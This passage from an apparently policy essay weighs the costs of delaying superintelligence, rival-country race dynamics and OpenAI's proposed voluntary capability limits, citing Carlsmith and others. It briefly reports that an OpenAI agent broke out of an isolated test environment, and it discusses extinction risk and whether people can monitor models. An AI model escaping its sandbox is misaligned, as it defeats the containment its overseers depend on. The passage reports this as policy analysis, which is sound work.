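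| Reduction in its chance | 6 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Value of the reduction | $6 million | $240 trillion |
| Benefit given up each year | $20 million | $10 trillion |
| Years of waiting | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of waiting | $60 million | $30 trillion |

For the solar farm, the catastrophe is the destruction of a rare habitat. A three-year review cuts the chance of this from 10 percent to 4 percent, a benefit worth a tenth of what the delay costs. Even a review that eliminated the risk would be worth only $10 million, the cost of six months' delay. A two-month survey that achieved the same 6-point reduction would cost about $3.3 million and be worth doing.

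For superintelligence, the loss is 8 billion lives, valued at $1 million each, excluding future generations. The yearly benefit is a little under a tenth of current world output. Waiting three years would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points in total.

Bostrom could fairly object that this benefit leaves out the lives superintelligence might save. If it prevented all 60 million deaths a year, that would add $60 trillion to the yearly benefit. Three years of waiting would then cost $210 trillion and would have to lower the risk by more than 2.6 points to be worthwhile. The 3-point reduction in the table would be just enough.

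So the answer for superintelligence depends on how much safer each year of waiting makes it, which nobody has measured. Carlsmith reaches a similar range without using money. He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and he expects that to be easy for at least the first few years.

The rule does not depend on the starting risk. If waiting can't reduce a 50 percent risk, that risk is no reason to wait, though it may be a reason never to build. Procedural delay, such as a three-year lawsuit, makes superintelligence safer only if safety research continues during it. A ban that also stopped the research would therefore cause the harms of delay and gain little. Waiting could even raise the risk if a less careful developer took the lead.

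### If another country builds it

If one county refuses a solar farm, it can be built in another, and most of the harm moves with it. But superintelligence could endanger a country that refused it even if it were built abroad. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that restricting research in democracies might not reduce the long-run danger, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue theirs. They want governments to spend heavily on expertise, secure testing and flexible legal powers before deciding what to forbid. Much of that would also be useful under any of the four designs.

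A country that paused alone might not stay ahead for long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. The estimate's margin of error runs from five to fourteen months, so catching up could take anywhere from about a year and a half to four years. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer computers for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

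But a rival may not want to race. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if the first builds superintelligence, 60 percent if the second does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Each country may prefer to rush if the other is rushing, since its own system seems safer to it and it would rather win. If the other is waiting, rushing adds 40 or 50 percentage points to everyone's risk of extinction, so waiting can be in a country's own interest. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is easier to escape than an arms race in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Mutual waiting works only if both governments believe the danger is real and each can check on the other.

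A domestic license would be hard to copy internationally because compliance would be harder to check. An American agency can read several companies' secrets without passing them on, and it needn't own any AI itself. An international agency would employ people from rival countries, and each government would expect its secrets to leak. Carlsmith still thinks that controls on advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years. A drafter could therefore make the American ban depend on other countries keeping to a similar one, and state what happens to the consent procedure if they stop.

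### Limits without a vote

OpenAI's leaders have proposed restraint without public consent. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

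This plan would avoid nearly every fault in housing and energy permitting, because no outsider could refuse anything. Companies could also act quickly. OpenAI said it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", when one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment in September. The plan's weakness is that a company that ignored the limits would gain on those that kept them. Constantin reports that the post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. The post leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

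Karpf raised the basic objection in September, when he responded to an earlier proposal by Amodei by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei has since published principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Voluntary limits only cover developers who are willing to hold back. Congress could make the same thresholds binding and require a license or a public vote before a company passed one. Congress would then have to explain to voters what a perplexity score meant for their safety.
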